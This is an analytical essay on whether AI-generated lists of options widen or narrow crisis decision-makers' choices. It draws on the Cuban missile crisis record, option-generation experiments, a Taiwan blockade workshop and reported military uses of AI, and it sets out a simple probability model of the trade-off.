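# Do AI-Generated Lists of Options Widen or Narrow Leaders' Choices in a Crisis?

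## What AI option lists are and what it means to widen a choice

An AI option list is a set of possible actions that an artificial-intelligence model writes for someone who has to make a decision. Suppose one country's navy has blockaded an island that a second country has promised to help, and the second country's leader meets her advisers in three hours. One adviser describes the situation to a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to write answers to prompts, and asks for possible responses. Within a minute he has ten, including escorting merchant ships through the blockade, flying in supplies, imposing sanctions, going to the United Nations, and offering the blockading government something it wants. He trims the list to one page and gives it to the leader.

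Little is known about how an AI-generated list of options affects the discussion that follows. The list may include a solution that no one in the room would have thought of. It may also end the search, because a leader with ten options and little time can easily stop looking for more. On another view, neither effect matters much, since finding options is seldom what goes wrong in a crisis. No published study appears to have tested the whole question by comparing real leaders deciding under real pressure with and without a list. The evidence is indirect and comes from the record of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, experiments on how people come up with options, tests of what AI models propose, and trials in which people work from a machine's suggestions.

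### Options, lists and what a group considers

Researchers have used the word "option" for quite different things. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, found at least four uses, ranging from any statement that bears on a goal to a particular way of throwing a basketball. They propose defining an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action, meaning an action that a person sees as possible and is considering but has not decided on. Option generation means forming these representations, as distinct from judging them or choosing among them. Most experiments on decisions skip this step because the experimenter gives participants the options.

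The definition distinguishes options from physical possibilities, goals and plans. An airlift may be physically possible, but it is not an option for a cabinet if nobody in it has thought of it. Ministers can also debate an escort mission as an option without knowing that it is impossible because the frigates are in dry dock. "The blockade ends" is a goal because it describes a state of the world, not an action. A plan is a sequence of steps with some commitment behind it. Militaries use the term "course of action" for one worked-out option in a plan.

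Options can also contain narrower options. Kalis and colleagues give the example of a holiday, where someone first decides to rent a cottage and then chooses the country. Likewise, a leader facing a blockade decides whether to resist, bargain or wait before anyone chooses a convoy's route. Ten ways of running a convoy therefore count as only one option when the leader is still making that first decision.

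This matters in a crisis because, as they note near the end of their article, a person who does not see a real possibility as an option can never act on it. That is a point of logic, and they say that their definitions rest on conceptual analysis, not experiments. They do cite one experiment of their own, in which people's behaviour and brain activity differed between choosing among options they had thought of themselves and choosing among options someone else had supplied. The scenarios were simple everyday ones, very different from the decisions a cabinet faces, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a leader treats an option on a list like an idea of her own.

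On this definition, a line on the adviser's page becomes an option for the leader only when somebody in the room treats it as something they might do. So it helps to distinguish the list (or menu) on the page from the consideration set, which is whatever the group actually weighs before it chooses. A list widens a choice if it makes the group more likely to consider a good option than it would have been without the list, and narrows the choice if it makes the group less likely to do so because people stop looking beyond the list. Whatever the list's length, both definitions compare what the group considers with the list to what the same group would have considered in the same hours without it, which no one can observe in a real crisis.

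A list also frames the options it contains. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "choice architecture" for the way people organise the context in which others decide, including how many choices there are, which one is the default and how each is described. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Intelligent Choices Reshape Decision-Making and Productivity* gives the example of software that presents a possible acquisition to a cautious committee as a "growth opportunity" instead of a "financial risk" to encourage bolder decisions. An adviser could likewise describe the same convoy operation as "restore free passage" or "risk a clash at sea". The article, produced jointly with Tata Consultancy Services, also claims that AI can surface hidden options, but it relies on interviews and examples and does not measure whether AI does this.

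Anchoring, in the strict sense, is the influence of a starting number on a later estimate. If someone first asks the navy whether the island's food will last more or less than 90 days, and then asks for a best guess, the guesses tend to drift towards 90. Writers on crisis decisions often use the word more loosely, for the influence of the first options seen on what people consider afterwards. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024), for example, describes anchoring bias as a tendency to fixate on the options that come first. The two effects may have something in common, but misjudging food stocks is a different failure from never thinking of a negotiated exchange, and experiments on numbers are at best indirect evidence about lists. A closer term is fixation, which means producing ideas similar to an example one has seen, even when better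 ones exist. Automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, could also keep people from finding better options, since those who trust the machine have less reason to go on searching.

### How far governments already use AI this way

The best-documented cases are American, and most of them involve something other than a list of crisis responses.

Everyday military use of AI is widespread and largely clerical. The Western Journal's *ChatGPT, Grok Officially Join Pentagon as Weapons of War* quotes a release in which the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) says that over 1.7 million of its more than 3 million personnel have used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models. The release's examples are market research for procurement staff and supply-chain management for logisticians. Some senior officers use AI for more than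 clerical work. Major General William Taylor, the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told DefenseScoop in October 2025 that "Chat and I are really close lately". His uses included supply predictions and intelligence forecasts, according to *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions as Pentagon Accelerates Technology Race* (2025).

Euronews' *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026) recounts American media reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, and in preparing an operation against Iran's supreme leader Ali Khamenei. Helping to prepare an operation is a different task from listing the ways a president could respond to another state's move.

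The case closest to the adviser's page involves a president. In December 2025, about a month before the capture of Maduro, Donald Trump reportedly spent hours at the White House questioning Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president. According to Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*, which relays an account from *Time* magazine, Grok described Maduro as a deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many would celebrate. The story rests on one unnamed person who was at the meeting, and it does not indicate that Grok recommended the capture. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two senior House Democrats have since asked the White House for a briefing. If the account is right, Trump asked Grok to forecast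 the effect of an option he already had in mind, but did not ask it for other options.

The options that AI systems draft for commanders are mostly tactical. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software for choosing what to strike. In July 2026 the US Army tested COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts and compares courses of action for battlefield planners, at Fort Irwin in California. Its developers hope to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, and DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* lists the effect on planning staffs' work as a question for later research. In one of the Air Force's trials, machines produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*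 (Collins, 2026). All of these tools start from a decision to fight. The leader facing a blockade has not made that decision, and some of her best options may involve no fighting.

For political and strategic choices, the available evidence is mainly about plans. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) says software agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight and test courses of action. It was written for Scale AI, a company that sells such systems. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) says in its abstract that the US government already uses language models to suggest courses of action, but its introduction describes tools that would do this for senior officials as "under development". Both statements can be true if staff officers use the models now and the tools for senior officials are still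 to come. The paper's example, in which an officer at US European Command enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack, is hypothetical.

People who work in national security expect AI to be used more in decision-making. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, most of them current or former US officials. The respondents ranked decision support among the largest military opportunities for AI, behind cyber defence and intelligence analysis, and 62 percent put machines speeding up decisions beyond human command among their top three concerns. The survey recorded opinions about what AI could do, not how often anyone asks it for options.

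### The Taiwan blockade workshop

The public cases don't include an adviser's page of options, so the closest thing to a test is a hypothetical one. Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wrote a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan. They then brought together technology and regional experts to discuss how AI would change the American response. They were interested in the speed of decisions, misperception, groupthink (the tendency of a close group to settle on one view and stop questioning it) and the balance of power between government departments. At one point they offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and explain the likely consequences of each.

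Chivvis and Kavanagh thought an assistant of this kind might widen the range of options. It could suggest unusual ideas, argue against the group's preferred strategy, or check whether the group had considered the major alternatives. They thought this could counter groupthink and anchoring in the loose sense.

They also thought it could do the opposite. If people have too much confidence in the system, they may converge on its view, and an analyst who doubts it may keep quiet. One participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Time pressure would make this worse, and those who kept quiet might include the experts with the most original ideas. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision would not necessarily help, because humans could formally make the decision while the system determined the choices in front of them.

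The authors seem to have been more surprised by the finding that AI might slow a decision down. When the experts heard about the assistant, they immediately wanted to know how the underlying system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its suggestions with the judgment of the specialists present. All of that takes time, which might be worthwhile if it leads to a better decision but could also leave the United States reacting one step behind China. The delay also makes it harder to widen the choice, though the authors do not make this point. If the meeting has a fixed end, examining the assistant's ten options leaves less time to think of others.

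Their point about government departments also applies to lists. The department that builds the system may build its own assumptions into it, and the Defense Department has the most money to build one. Its system could list different options than the State Department's would. The workshop's assistant illustrates the risk, since it supplied courses of *military* action. A leader who took its output for the full range of responses would have had no diplomatic offer to consider.

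The workshop did not measure how AI affects the options people consider. The assistant was imaginary, no second group worked through the blockade without it, and the article reports neither the number of participants nor the number of options they considered. The claim that "AI might combat groupthink or make it worse" is consistent with any outcome. The demand for explanations is somewhat better evidence, because it is something the experts did, not just something they predicted. But they were specialists in a workshop exercise in 2024. Ministers three nights into a real blockade might ask fewer questions, and officials who have used a chatbot at work every day for a year might ask fewer still.

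### When a list helps and when it hurts

A small calculation shows how the workshop's two opposing effects trade off. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for a crisis cabinet. Suppose there is one good option. Let p be the chance that the group finds it unaided, and q the chance that the list contains it. Let s be the share by which the list reduces the group's own chance of finding it, whether through fixation, deference to the machine or lost time.

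The good option can now reach the table in two ways. It may be on the list, which has probability q. Or the list may lack it, with probability 1 − q, and the group may find it anyway, with the reduced chance p × (1 − s). If the two searches are independent, the chance that the group considers the good option is

q + (1 − q) × p × (1 − s)

The list widens the choice when this exceeds p, which happens when the quality of the list, q, is greater than p × s / (1 − p × (1 − s)).

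Suppose the group has a 40 percent chance on its own (p = 0.4) and seeing the list halves that chance (s = 0.5). The list then helps only if q exceeds 0.25. A list with q = 0.6 raises the overall chance from 0.4 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, while one with q = 0.1 lowers it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

The threshold rises with the strength of the group. With s still at 0.5, a group that would find the option 80 percent of the time without a list benefits only if q is above 0.67, while a group that would find it 10 percent of the time benefits if q is above about 0.05. The same list could therefore help an inexperienced staff and harm a strong one. If s is zero, the list can never do harm by this measure, so the case for narrowing depends on people searching less, or less well, once they have a list.

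Independence is the weakest assumption here. A language model learns from what people have written, and advisers have read much of the same history and strategy, so the two may well miss the same things. Under independence, a list with q = 0.3 raises the chance slightly, from 0.4 to 0.44. But if the list contains the good option only in cases where the group would have found it anyway, the chance falls to 0.35 with the same q and s. The list covers 0.3 of the group's 0.4, and the group's search at half strength recovers 0.05 of the remaining 0.1. In this extreme case, a list has to be better than the group before it helps.

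The formula also treats every listed option as considered, although a tired leader may never read the ninth. The group may also consider an option and then reject it. If leaders adopt a good option one time in four when they consider it, the good list above raises the chance of adoption from 0.10 to 0.17, a much smaller gain than the rise in the chance of consideration from 0.4 to 0.68.

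## How the blockade and the missile trade became options in 1962

The calculation above needs a value for p, the chance that a group finds a good option by itself, and few historical cases can help estimate it. The best-recorded is the Cuban missile crisis. On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. From 16 October President John F. Kennedy met with a group of advisers later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. He secretly taped many of the meetings, and the recordings often show who raised an option, on which day, and what the others replied.

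Accounts of how the crisis ended focus mostly on two options. One was a naval blockade of Cuba, which Kennedy announced on 22 October as a "quarantine". The other was a secret promise, on 27 October, to remove American missiles from Turkey. Nobody at the first meeting proposed either as a solution, although both Turkey and the word "blockade" came up.

### The first day

The early talk was mostly about bombing. At the first meeting, transcribed in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered a choice between a quick air strike and a slower build-up of pressure through allies and messages to Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The slower course included cutting Cuba off from trade and air traffic, but for the moment without a "forceful blockade". Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said any air strike had to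 come before the missiles were operational and had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear storage sites too. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a naval blockade, but at the same time as the strike, to stop more weapons arriving.

Kennedy then sorted what he had heard into a numbered list: a strike on the missile bases, a broader strike, both strikes together with a blockade, and the question of how far to consult allies. His brother Robert, the attorney general, added invasion as a fifth. So the blockade was on the president's list at the first meeting, but only as an addition to bombing. By the end of the meeting Kennedy had cut the list to a limited strike, a general strike and an invasion, and said they were "certainly going to do number one". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, asked whether he had definitely ruled out a political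 track. Someone, probably Taylor, replied that they would develop both.

In the division of work that followed, the Pentagon was to study a quick air strike and a possible invasion, while the State Department looked for a way to act fast without surprising allies, as Naftali and Zelikow explain in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Neither assignment included a blockade as an alternative.

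That evening McNamara outlined three courses of action. According to the transcript in the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*, he described one as a course "we haven't discussed but lies in between" the political and the military. The United States would announce open surveillance of Cuba, blockade any further offensive weapons, and say that it would attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made an offensive move. He added at once that this had "some major defects". Nobody took it up. Rusk and Kennedy went on to discuss the loss of surprise that an announcement would cause, and Kennedy was soon numbering options again: missiles only, a general air strike, invasion. Near the end he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for his thoughts, phrasing the question as "Between one and two?"

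That question is a small example of a list limiting a conversation. McNamara had described a middle course less than an hour and a half earlier, but the president's numbered options left it out. Johnson said he had nothing to add, so we can't know how he would have answered a more open question.

After Kennedy left, McNamara tried again with those who stayed behind. He told them that they had not discussed some major alternatives enough and that he wanted them on paper. In arguing for the middle course, he said he did not think the missiles changed the military balance. But Kennedy had publicly promised to act if offensive weapons appeared in Cuba, so the government had to do something, and searching ships would count. Taylor distinguished a blockade that stops all ships from one that only searches them. Bundy pointed out that if a ship refused to stop, the navy would have to shoot. George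 Ball, the under secretary of state, wondered whether a blockade might involve the country more deeply than an attack would. McNamara conceded that it might, and said he did not want to argue for the idea, which was not "a perfect solution by any means". But he thought it did not look so bad once one had worked through the others.

### From an addition to an alternative

About fifteen officials met at the State Department for several hours on 17 October, while Kennedy was campaigning in Connecticut. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) identifies this as the first time his advisers discussed the pros and cons of a blockade in detail. Late that night Robert Kennedy summed up five options: an ultimatum followed by a strike, a limited strike without warning, a political warning followed by a naval blockade, a large strike after political preparation, and an immediate invasion.

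Officials still meant different things by "blockade." Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, and two other officials wanted a complete blockade with a declaration of war on Cuba. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, recommended in a memo that night a blockade with a demand that Cuba start removing the weapons, and an air strike if it refused. Ball's memo proposed a blockade that might in time bring down Castro. The Joint Chiefs still treated a blockade as a complement to bombing and assumed that it would require a declaration of war.

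Overnight, analysts found sites for longer-range missiles. At the White House on the morning of 18 October, McNamara, who had brought up the middle course two days before, argued that a full invasion was the only military action worth considering. Thompson argued for the blockade. He doubted that the Soviets would resist it if they could see it had a legal basis, and he wanted to make it as easy as possible for Khrushchev to back down. Robert Kennedy asked someone to explain the plan because the president "hasn't heard the explanation of the blockade", though a paper describing it as "course number two" was already in front of the president. Robert Kennedy then objected that a blockade would be "a very slow death". The president objected that Khrushchev could carry on building with what he already had in Cuba.

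By midnight, opinion had moved from an air strike towards a blockade, according to a note that Kennedy dictated after another meeting. He said he wanted to avoid declaring war so that people would see "a limited blockade for a limited purpose". His military chiefs disliked the plan. According to W. W. Norton's *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2001), the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, told him the next morning that it was nearly as bad as giving in to Hitler at Munich in 1938. The advisers also remained divided. Bundy now wanted an air strike, and so did Dillon, whose memo had recommended a blockade two nights earlier.

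Kennedy heard both cases on 20 October and chose the blockade, keeping the air strike in reserve. According to *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026), McNamara relied on an intelligence estimate that Soviet ships would not force their way through. He opposed an ultimatum threatening an air attack as too risky, and he admitted that the blockade would take a long time to work.

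### Was the blockade a new idea?

Officials had discussed a blockade almost two months before the group considered it in October 1962, although popular accounts sometimes present it as a third way that the group invented when its only options were bombing and inaction. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wrote a memorandum on a meeting in Rusk's office on 21 August at which officials discussed what to do if Soviet missiles appeared in Cuba (in *Cuban Missile Crisis CIA Documents*, edited by McAuliffe, 1992). The options included a blockade of Soviet-bloc shipping and a total blockade of the island. The officials feared that the Soviets would respond by blockading Berlin, which was still a main objection in October. Early that month, Admiral Robert Dennison, who commanded American forces in the Atlantic, told his fleet to be ready to impose a blockade. Republican critics of the administration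 had also called publicly for one during that autumn's election campaign.

The group changed the purpose of the blockade. In the military's plans it accompanied an attack, and Taylor and Kennedy both spoke of it that way at the first meeting. By 20 October it had become a first step that might make an attack unnecessary, with the strike held back in case the blockade failed. The group also narrowed its scope, so that the navy would stop offensive weapons and let other cargo through. For example, according to an intelligence note of 25 October in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the crew of the tanker *Bucharest* told the Americans on request that they were carrying petroleum products, and the ship went on its way.

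On 19 October, Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, suggested calling the blockade a "defensive quarantine". A blockade was traditionally an act of war, whereas a quarantine backed by the Organization of American States could be presented as collective self-defence. The new name let the administration do without the declaration of war that the Joint Chiefs and Thompson had thought necessary. It is a good example of choice architecture, since the ships and their positions would have been much the same under either name.

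The new option was therefore a specific version of a broader one. Officials had known that a blockade was an option since August, but they needed several days of argument to arrive at one that Kennedy was willing to order. Kalis and colleagues describe a comparable case, in which a holiday-maker settles on a cottage before settling on a country.

### The missiles in Turkey

The missile trade has a separate history, and more of it took place outside the meetings of Kennedy's advisers. The missiles were about fifteen American Jupiters. Naftali and Zelikow note that the administration had thought of abandoning their deployment in the spring of 1961, but Turkey wanted them, and after Khrushchev's threats over Berlin at the Vienna summit that June, a cancellation could have looked like weakness. In a directive of 23 August 1962, the White House asked the Pentagon what it could do to get them out.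 Removing the Jupiters was therefore an option well before the crisis, though it was not yet connected to Cuba.

Turkey first came up on 16 October, as an explanation of what Khrushchev was doing. Rusk passed on McCone's suggestion that the Soviets wanted Americans to learn what living under nearby missiles was like. That evening Kennedy remarked that it was as if the United States had begun putting missiles in Turkey, which would be dangerous, and someone, probably Bundy, replied, "Well, we did, Mr. President." The advisers were already thinking about bargains. One, probably Ball, guessed that the missiles might be a "trading ploy", but he expected Khrushchev to ask for Berlin.

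On 17 October Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wrote to Kennedy and urged him to make clear, before starting any military action, that the existence of missile bases anywhere was negotiable. The next day Kennedy imagined telling Khrushchev that "if you begin to pull them out, we'll take ours out of Turkey". He later said that the only offer that would make sense was the Turkish missiles, which would give Khrushchev a way out. Bundy thought the offer would be just as useful in a message sent at the moment of a surprise attack. Rusk worried that a direct exchange of Cuba for Turkey would be "quite serious". McNamara expected that the United States would lose at least its missiles in Turkey and Italy. At this stage the trade was discussed as an addition to other courses of action, much as the blockade had been on the first morning.

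The idea of a trade came up again on 20 October, when McNamara told the meeting that the missiles would leave Cuba only if the United States offered something in return. Stevenson proposed giving up both the Jupiters and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Kennedy sharply refused to give up Guantánamo. According to the minutes in JFK: The Last Speech, he accepted that the Jupiters might have to go if the Soviets raised the matter, but he would not yet offer to remove them himself. Accounts that credit the trade to Khrushchev's letter a week later overlook this earlier discussion.

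The proposal became public on 25 October, when the columnist Walter Lippmann suggested exchanging the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba, but on 27 October he publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters as well. Soviet officials may have taken Lippmann's column for a hint from the White House, but the timing alone does not prove that it prompted the demand. *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, which McGeorge Bundy transcribed from the tapes and James Blight edited, opens with the advisers trying to work out which letter contained the real offer. Kennedy argued that most of the world would see the exchange as fair, but most of his advisers feared it would harm Turkey and NATO.

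Kennedy and his advisers decided to answer the two letters differently. Kennedy's public reply took up Khrushchev's proposal that the United States promise not to invade Cuba. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that there could be no public deal over Turkey but that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months. Rusk had suggested this approach in a meeting of a few advisers, and the rest of ExComm did not know about it. Rusk also prepared a fallback with the president. Andrew Cordier, a former UN official then at Columbia University, would hold a statement proposing the missile trade. If Kennedy gave the signal, Cordier would pass it to the UN secretary-general, U Thant, who would present it as his own, so that Kennedy could accept a request from the United Nations instead of a Soviet demand. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles,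 and Kennedy never needed the statement. Rusk kept the plan secret until 1987.

Kennedy's inner circle thus contributed less to the missile trade than to the blockade. Officials had wanted the Jupiters out for their own reasons, Stevenson wrote from outside the White House meetings, Lippmann was a journalist, and the demand came from Moscow. The inner circle added a way to meet that demand without appearing to.

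### Who writes the list

The political scientist Graham Allison made the crisis a standard case in the study of government decisions, first in a 1969 article and then in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. He explained the same events with three models. In the rational actor model, the government behaves like one person who compares the alternatives and picks the best, and it chooses the blockade as a middle course between doing nothing and attacking. In the organizational process model, leaders choose from what their organisations have already prepared. In the governmental politics model, the decision results from bargaining between officials with different interests and amounts of power.

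The strongest claim about lists comes from Allison's organizational model. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, quote his argument that an organization's short list reflects its interest in "controlling, rather than presenting, choices", for instance by placing one real alternative between two extremes. The tapes, which Allison did not have, give this some support. On the evening of 16 October, Kennedy was interested in a strike on the missiles alone, and McNamara admitted that the Pentagon had no specific plan for one: "we ought to provide you that option. We haven't done this." Taylor reported that the Joint Chiefs would rather take no military action than carry out such a limited strike. Kennedy told the group not to let the Chiefs "knock us out on this one".

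The planners then produced a written list of five air attacks, ranging from 52 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against the missile and nuclear storage sites to 2,002 as a prelude to invasion. The totals later grew, partly because staff added escorts, attacks on air defences and reconnaissance flights. Taylor told his fellow chiefs that they were "defeating yourselves with your own cleverness". A reader could have compared the five options carefully without ever thinking of a blockade. But Kennedy asked for a missing plan and got it, which counts against strong versions of the claim that organisations decide what a president may choose.

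More generally, Bendor and Hammond find it hard to tell which assumptions each of Allison's models depends on, or where the organizational model ends and the political one begins. They also argue that many of his hypotheses follow only loosely from the assumptions. On their reading, the remark about short lists is best taken as a shrewd observation that Allison's theory does not prove. McNamara's conduct also fits the remark only in part. His three courses on the first evening had exactly the shape Allison described, a middle option between two he thought worse, but he kept telling people that he was not arguing for the middle one.

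### Options that grow out of objections

For his 1983 article *Decision Making by Objection and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Paul Anderson studied archival records of the group's discussions. He found that its members usually considered courses of action one at a time, deciding yes or no on each, rather than comparing rival options and choosing the best. They also discovered some of their goals as they deliberated, and worried more about avoiding failure than about achieving success.

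In outline, Anderson's model starts with a group that has a problem and a vague idea of what would count as solving it. Someone proposes an action. If nobody objects, the group adopts it. If someone objects that it would have a bad result, avoiding that result becomes a new goal that later proposals have to meet. The group may amend the proposal, drop it or turn to another, and it stops when it has one that nobody objects to strongly enough to block.

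On the evening of 16 October, for example, Robert Kennedy objected that the Soviets could send more missiles six months after an air strike. McNamara answered that any limited strike would need a blockade afterwards. Robert Kennedy pointed out that the navy would then have to sink Russian ships, and McNamara took that as a reason to write down the alternatives and their consequences that night. Within about a minute, Robert Kennedy's objections had led McNamara to raise a blockade as an option and then to call for analysis. Ball's comparison of a surprise attack with Pearl Harbor had a similar effect over a longer period. McNamara's conditions for an air strike at the first meeting did not include avoiding a surprise attack, but by 18 October people were judging every plan by whether it gave Khrushchev a warning.

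There are good reasons to doubt that Anderson's model is a full description. Anderson relied on minutes, long before scholars published most of the tapes as transcripts in 1997, and a note-taker's summary can make a conversation look more orderly than it was. The group also sometimes compared whole options, as with Robert Kennedy's list of five on 17 October and the cases for the blockade and the air strike that the president heard on 20 October. Finally, "objection" is such a broad term that almost any discussion of a hard choice contains many of them, so finding objections in the record is weak evidence that they drove the decision.

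### What the group stopped saying

The sociologist David Gibson asked how a group can settle on one option when every option looks bad. He used audio recordings of the advisers' meetings, which preserve interruptions and unfinished sentences that minutes leave out. In *Avoiding catastrophe* (Gibson, 2011), he argues that the advisers mainly told stories about the future, of the form "if we do this, they will do that", and that an option became acceptable when people could tell a tolerable story about it.

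The blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and the crews on the island could finish their work while the navy searched ships. If the blockade failed, the United States would then have to bomb missiles that were ready to fire. Gibson argues that Kennedy's choice of the blockade depended on the group no longer talking this scenario through to its end. Speakers left the danger out, held back from saying it, or put it vaguely. When someone did mention it, others failed to respond or cut the speaker off.

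On 18 October, according to the transcript, Kennedy asked what they would do about the weapons already in Cuba. Thompson said that they would demand their removal, keep watch, and take them out if the crews armed them. He added, "And then maybe do it." A little later Thompson began to say that they might or would act if the missiles became operational, but Kennedy interrupted with Khrushchev's likely reply, which he did not finish either. Nobody described the attack itself. On 20 October McNamara listed the disadvantages of a blockade as the time it would take, political trouble at home and an appearance of American weakness. He did not include an attack on operational missiles.

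But silence is hard to use as evidence, because people do not always repeat what they think others know. Kennedy and several of his advisers had heard McNamara say on the first morning that any air strike should come before the missiles were operational. Taylor also raised the danger of waiting on 20 October, when he argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles. The tapes do not cover the State Department meetings of 17 and 19 October, where much of the case for the blockade took shape. Gibson's account is persuasive about how conversation can make an option easier to choose, but less so about whether conversation decided this choice.

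Gibson's study points to an awkward trade-off for anyone designing an option list. A list that fully described the worst consequence of each option would have been more honest, and it would have kept Kennedy's attention on the bombing of operational missiles all week. If Gibson is right, the blockade might then have lost its support.

### Would a list have helped?

If Kennedy had been given a list of ten options at the first meeting, it would almost certainly have included a blockade. That would have added little, because Taylor mentioned one within the hour. A narrower entry would have been more useful: searching ships for offensive weapons as a first step, with the air strike in reserve. Spelling this out might have saved two days. But Kennedy might also have left it out of his own numbered options, as he did with McNamara's middle course after hearing it that same evening.

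The value of p depended heavily on time. If Kennedy had had to decide by the evening of 16 October, he would have been choosing between attacks of different sizes. By the night of 18 October, a limited blockade was the leading option. The group had those days because the public did not yet know about the missiles, but secrecy also restricted who could contribute. On the first morning, Kennedy wanted only two of the State Department's Soviet specialists, Charles Bohlen and Thompson, to know. Bohlen soon left for Paris, and the case for the blockade on 18 October rested largely on Thompson. An AI-generated list might help most when secrecy keeps knowledgeable people out of the room, although the events of 1962 cannot test this.

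A list written at the start of the crisis could have included trading the Jupiters, which Kennedy proposed on the third day, but it could not have included everything that mattered later. Khrushchev's letters of 26 and 27 October first showed that he would accept a promise not to invade Cuba, and that he would ask for the Jupiters in public, which made a secret answer necessary.

The 1962 crisis is also only one case. In *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, Kim and Martín (2021) trace the positions of five leading participants from 16 to 20 October. They acknowledge that a single case makes a weak research design, and try to compensate by treating each person as a separate observation. But the five heard each other's arguments all week, so these observations are far from independent. Their explanation also differs from Anderson's and Gibson's. They find that advisers' views followed their estimates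 of whether the Soviets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If they are right, the options under consideration depended more on intelligence reports than on how people talked.

People who study the crisis also know that it ended without war, which makes the blockade look like the good option the group had to find. The advisers did not know how the crisis would end, and on 18 October Thompson himself thought a blockade would probably lead to the same outcome as a strike. If a Soviet ship had resisted and the fighting had spread, historians would be searching the same transcripts for the reason nobody had pressed harder for another option.

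## The case that AI lists widen a leader's choices

The case for AI-generated lists starts with the short list that leaders usually get now from a few officials who have little time and departments to represent. If those officials leave out most of the good options, even a mediocre list can help, so the case doesn't depend on a language model being a good strategist. In the terms of the earlier calculation, p is low, so q does not have to be high. On this view, it is unfair to compare an AI-generated list with a long, open-minded discussion, because a leader who must decide in three hours won't have one. Under a 2023 handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, a commander with extremely little planning time can even tell the staff to develop a single course of action.

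### How much people leave out

Some of the most careful measurements of the options people miss come from the University of Oklahoma, where the psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues studied option generation, which they called "act generation", for the US Navy. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises six years of this work. In the main task, students played student representatives on the university's parking committee and listed every way they could think of to ease the shortage of spaces. In another, they looked for ways to help a Canadian friend who had no money, no credit and no right to work in the United States. Students in the first study had no time limit.

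The researchers pooled everyone's answers and sorted them into a tree, because simply counting ideas would have rewarded a student who listed ten places to build a car park. The "limbs" were general approaches, such as building new spaces or reducing the number of people who need to park, and the "branches" were the main ways of carrying out each approach. Other people then rated how useful each idea was. To score a student, the researchers added up the ratings of that student's ideas, starting with the best, and compared the total with what the best ideas in the whole tree would have earned. The ratings of the ten best parking ideas added up to 616, so a student whose only good ideas were a high-rise car park (77.5) and cheaper parking stickers for carpools (55) would have 132.5 out of 616.

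The typical student wrote down about 11 ideas, of which two or three were good enough to consider seriously. The tree contained at least 25 ideas that good, so the typical student missed about nine in ten. Only 7 percent of students thought of the highest-rated idea, improving the trolley and local transit services, while 63 percent suggested a high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was covering heavily at the time.

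The students did not realise how much they had missed. When the researchers asked in a follow-up study how many good ideas remained, the median answers were between 2.5 and 3. Gettys suggested that people use the same memory to produce ideas and to judge whether any are missing, so they cannot tell that an idea is missing if it does not come to mind. In his words, people feel "fat and happy" about their lists when they should feel "thin and worried". People who think they have nearly finished may stop searching even without a machine's list, which is a problem for the claim that such a list ends the search.

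By the earlier formula, if p is 0.07, as it was for the best parking idea, and seeing a list halves a person's own chance of finding that idea, the list helps whenever q exceeds about 0.04. But leaders have staffs. If ten people each had a 7 percent chance and worked separately, the chance that at least one of them found the idea would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 0.52, and the list would help only if q exceeded about 0.35. Most staffs also talk to each other, which can reduce some of this advantage. In one of the Oklahoma experiments, pairs who discussed the parking problem did not do significantly better than one person alone, while pairs who worked separately and had their lists merged by the researchers did better than the pairs who talked.

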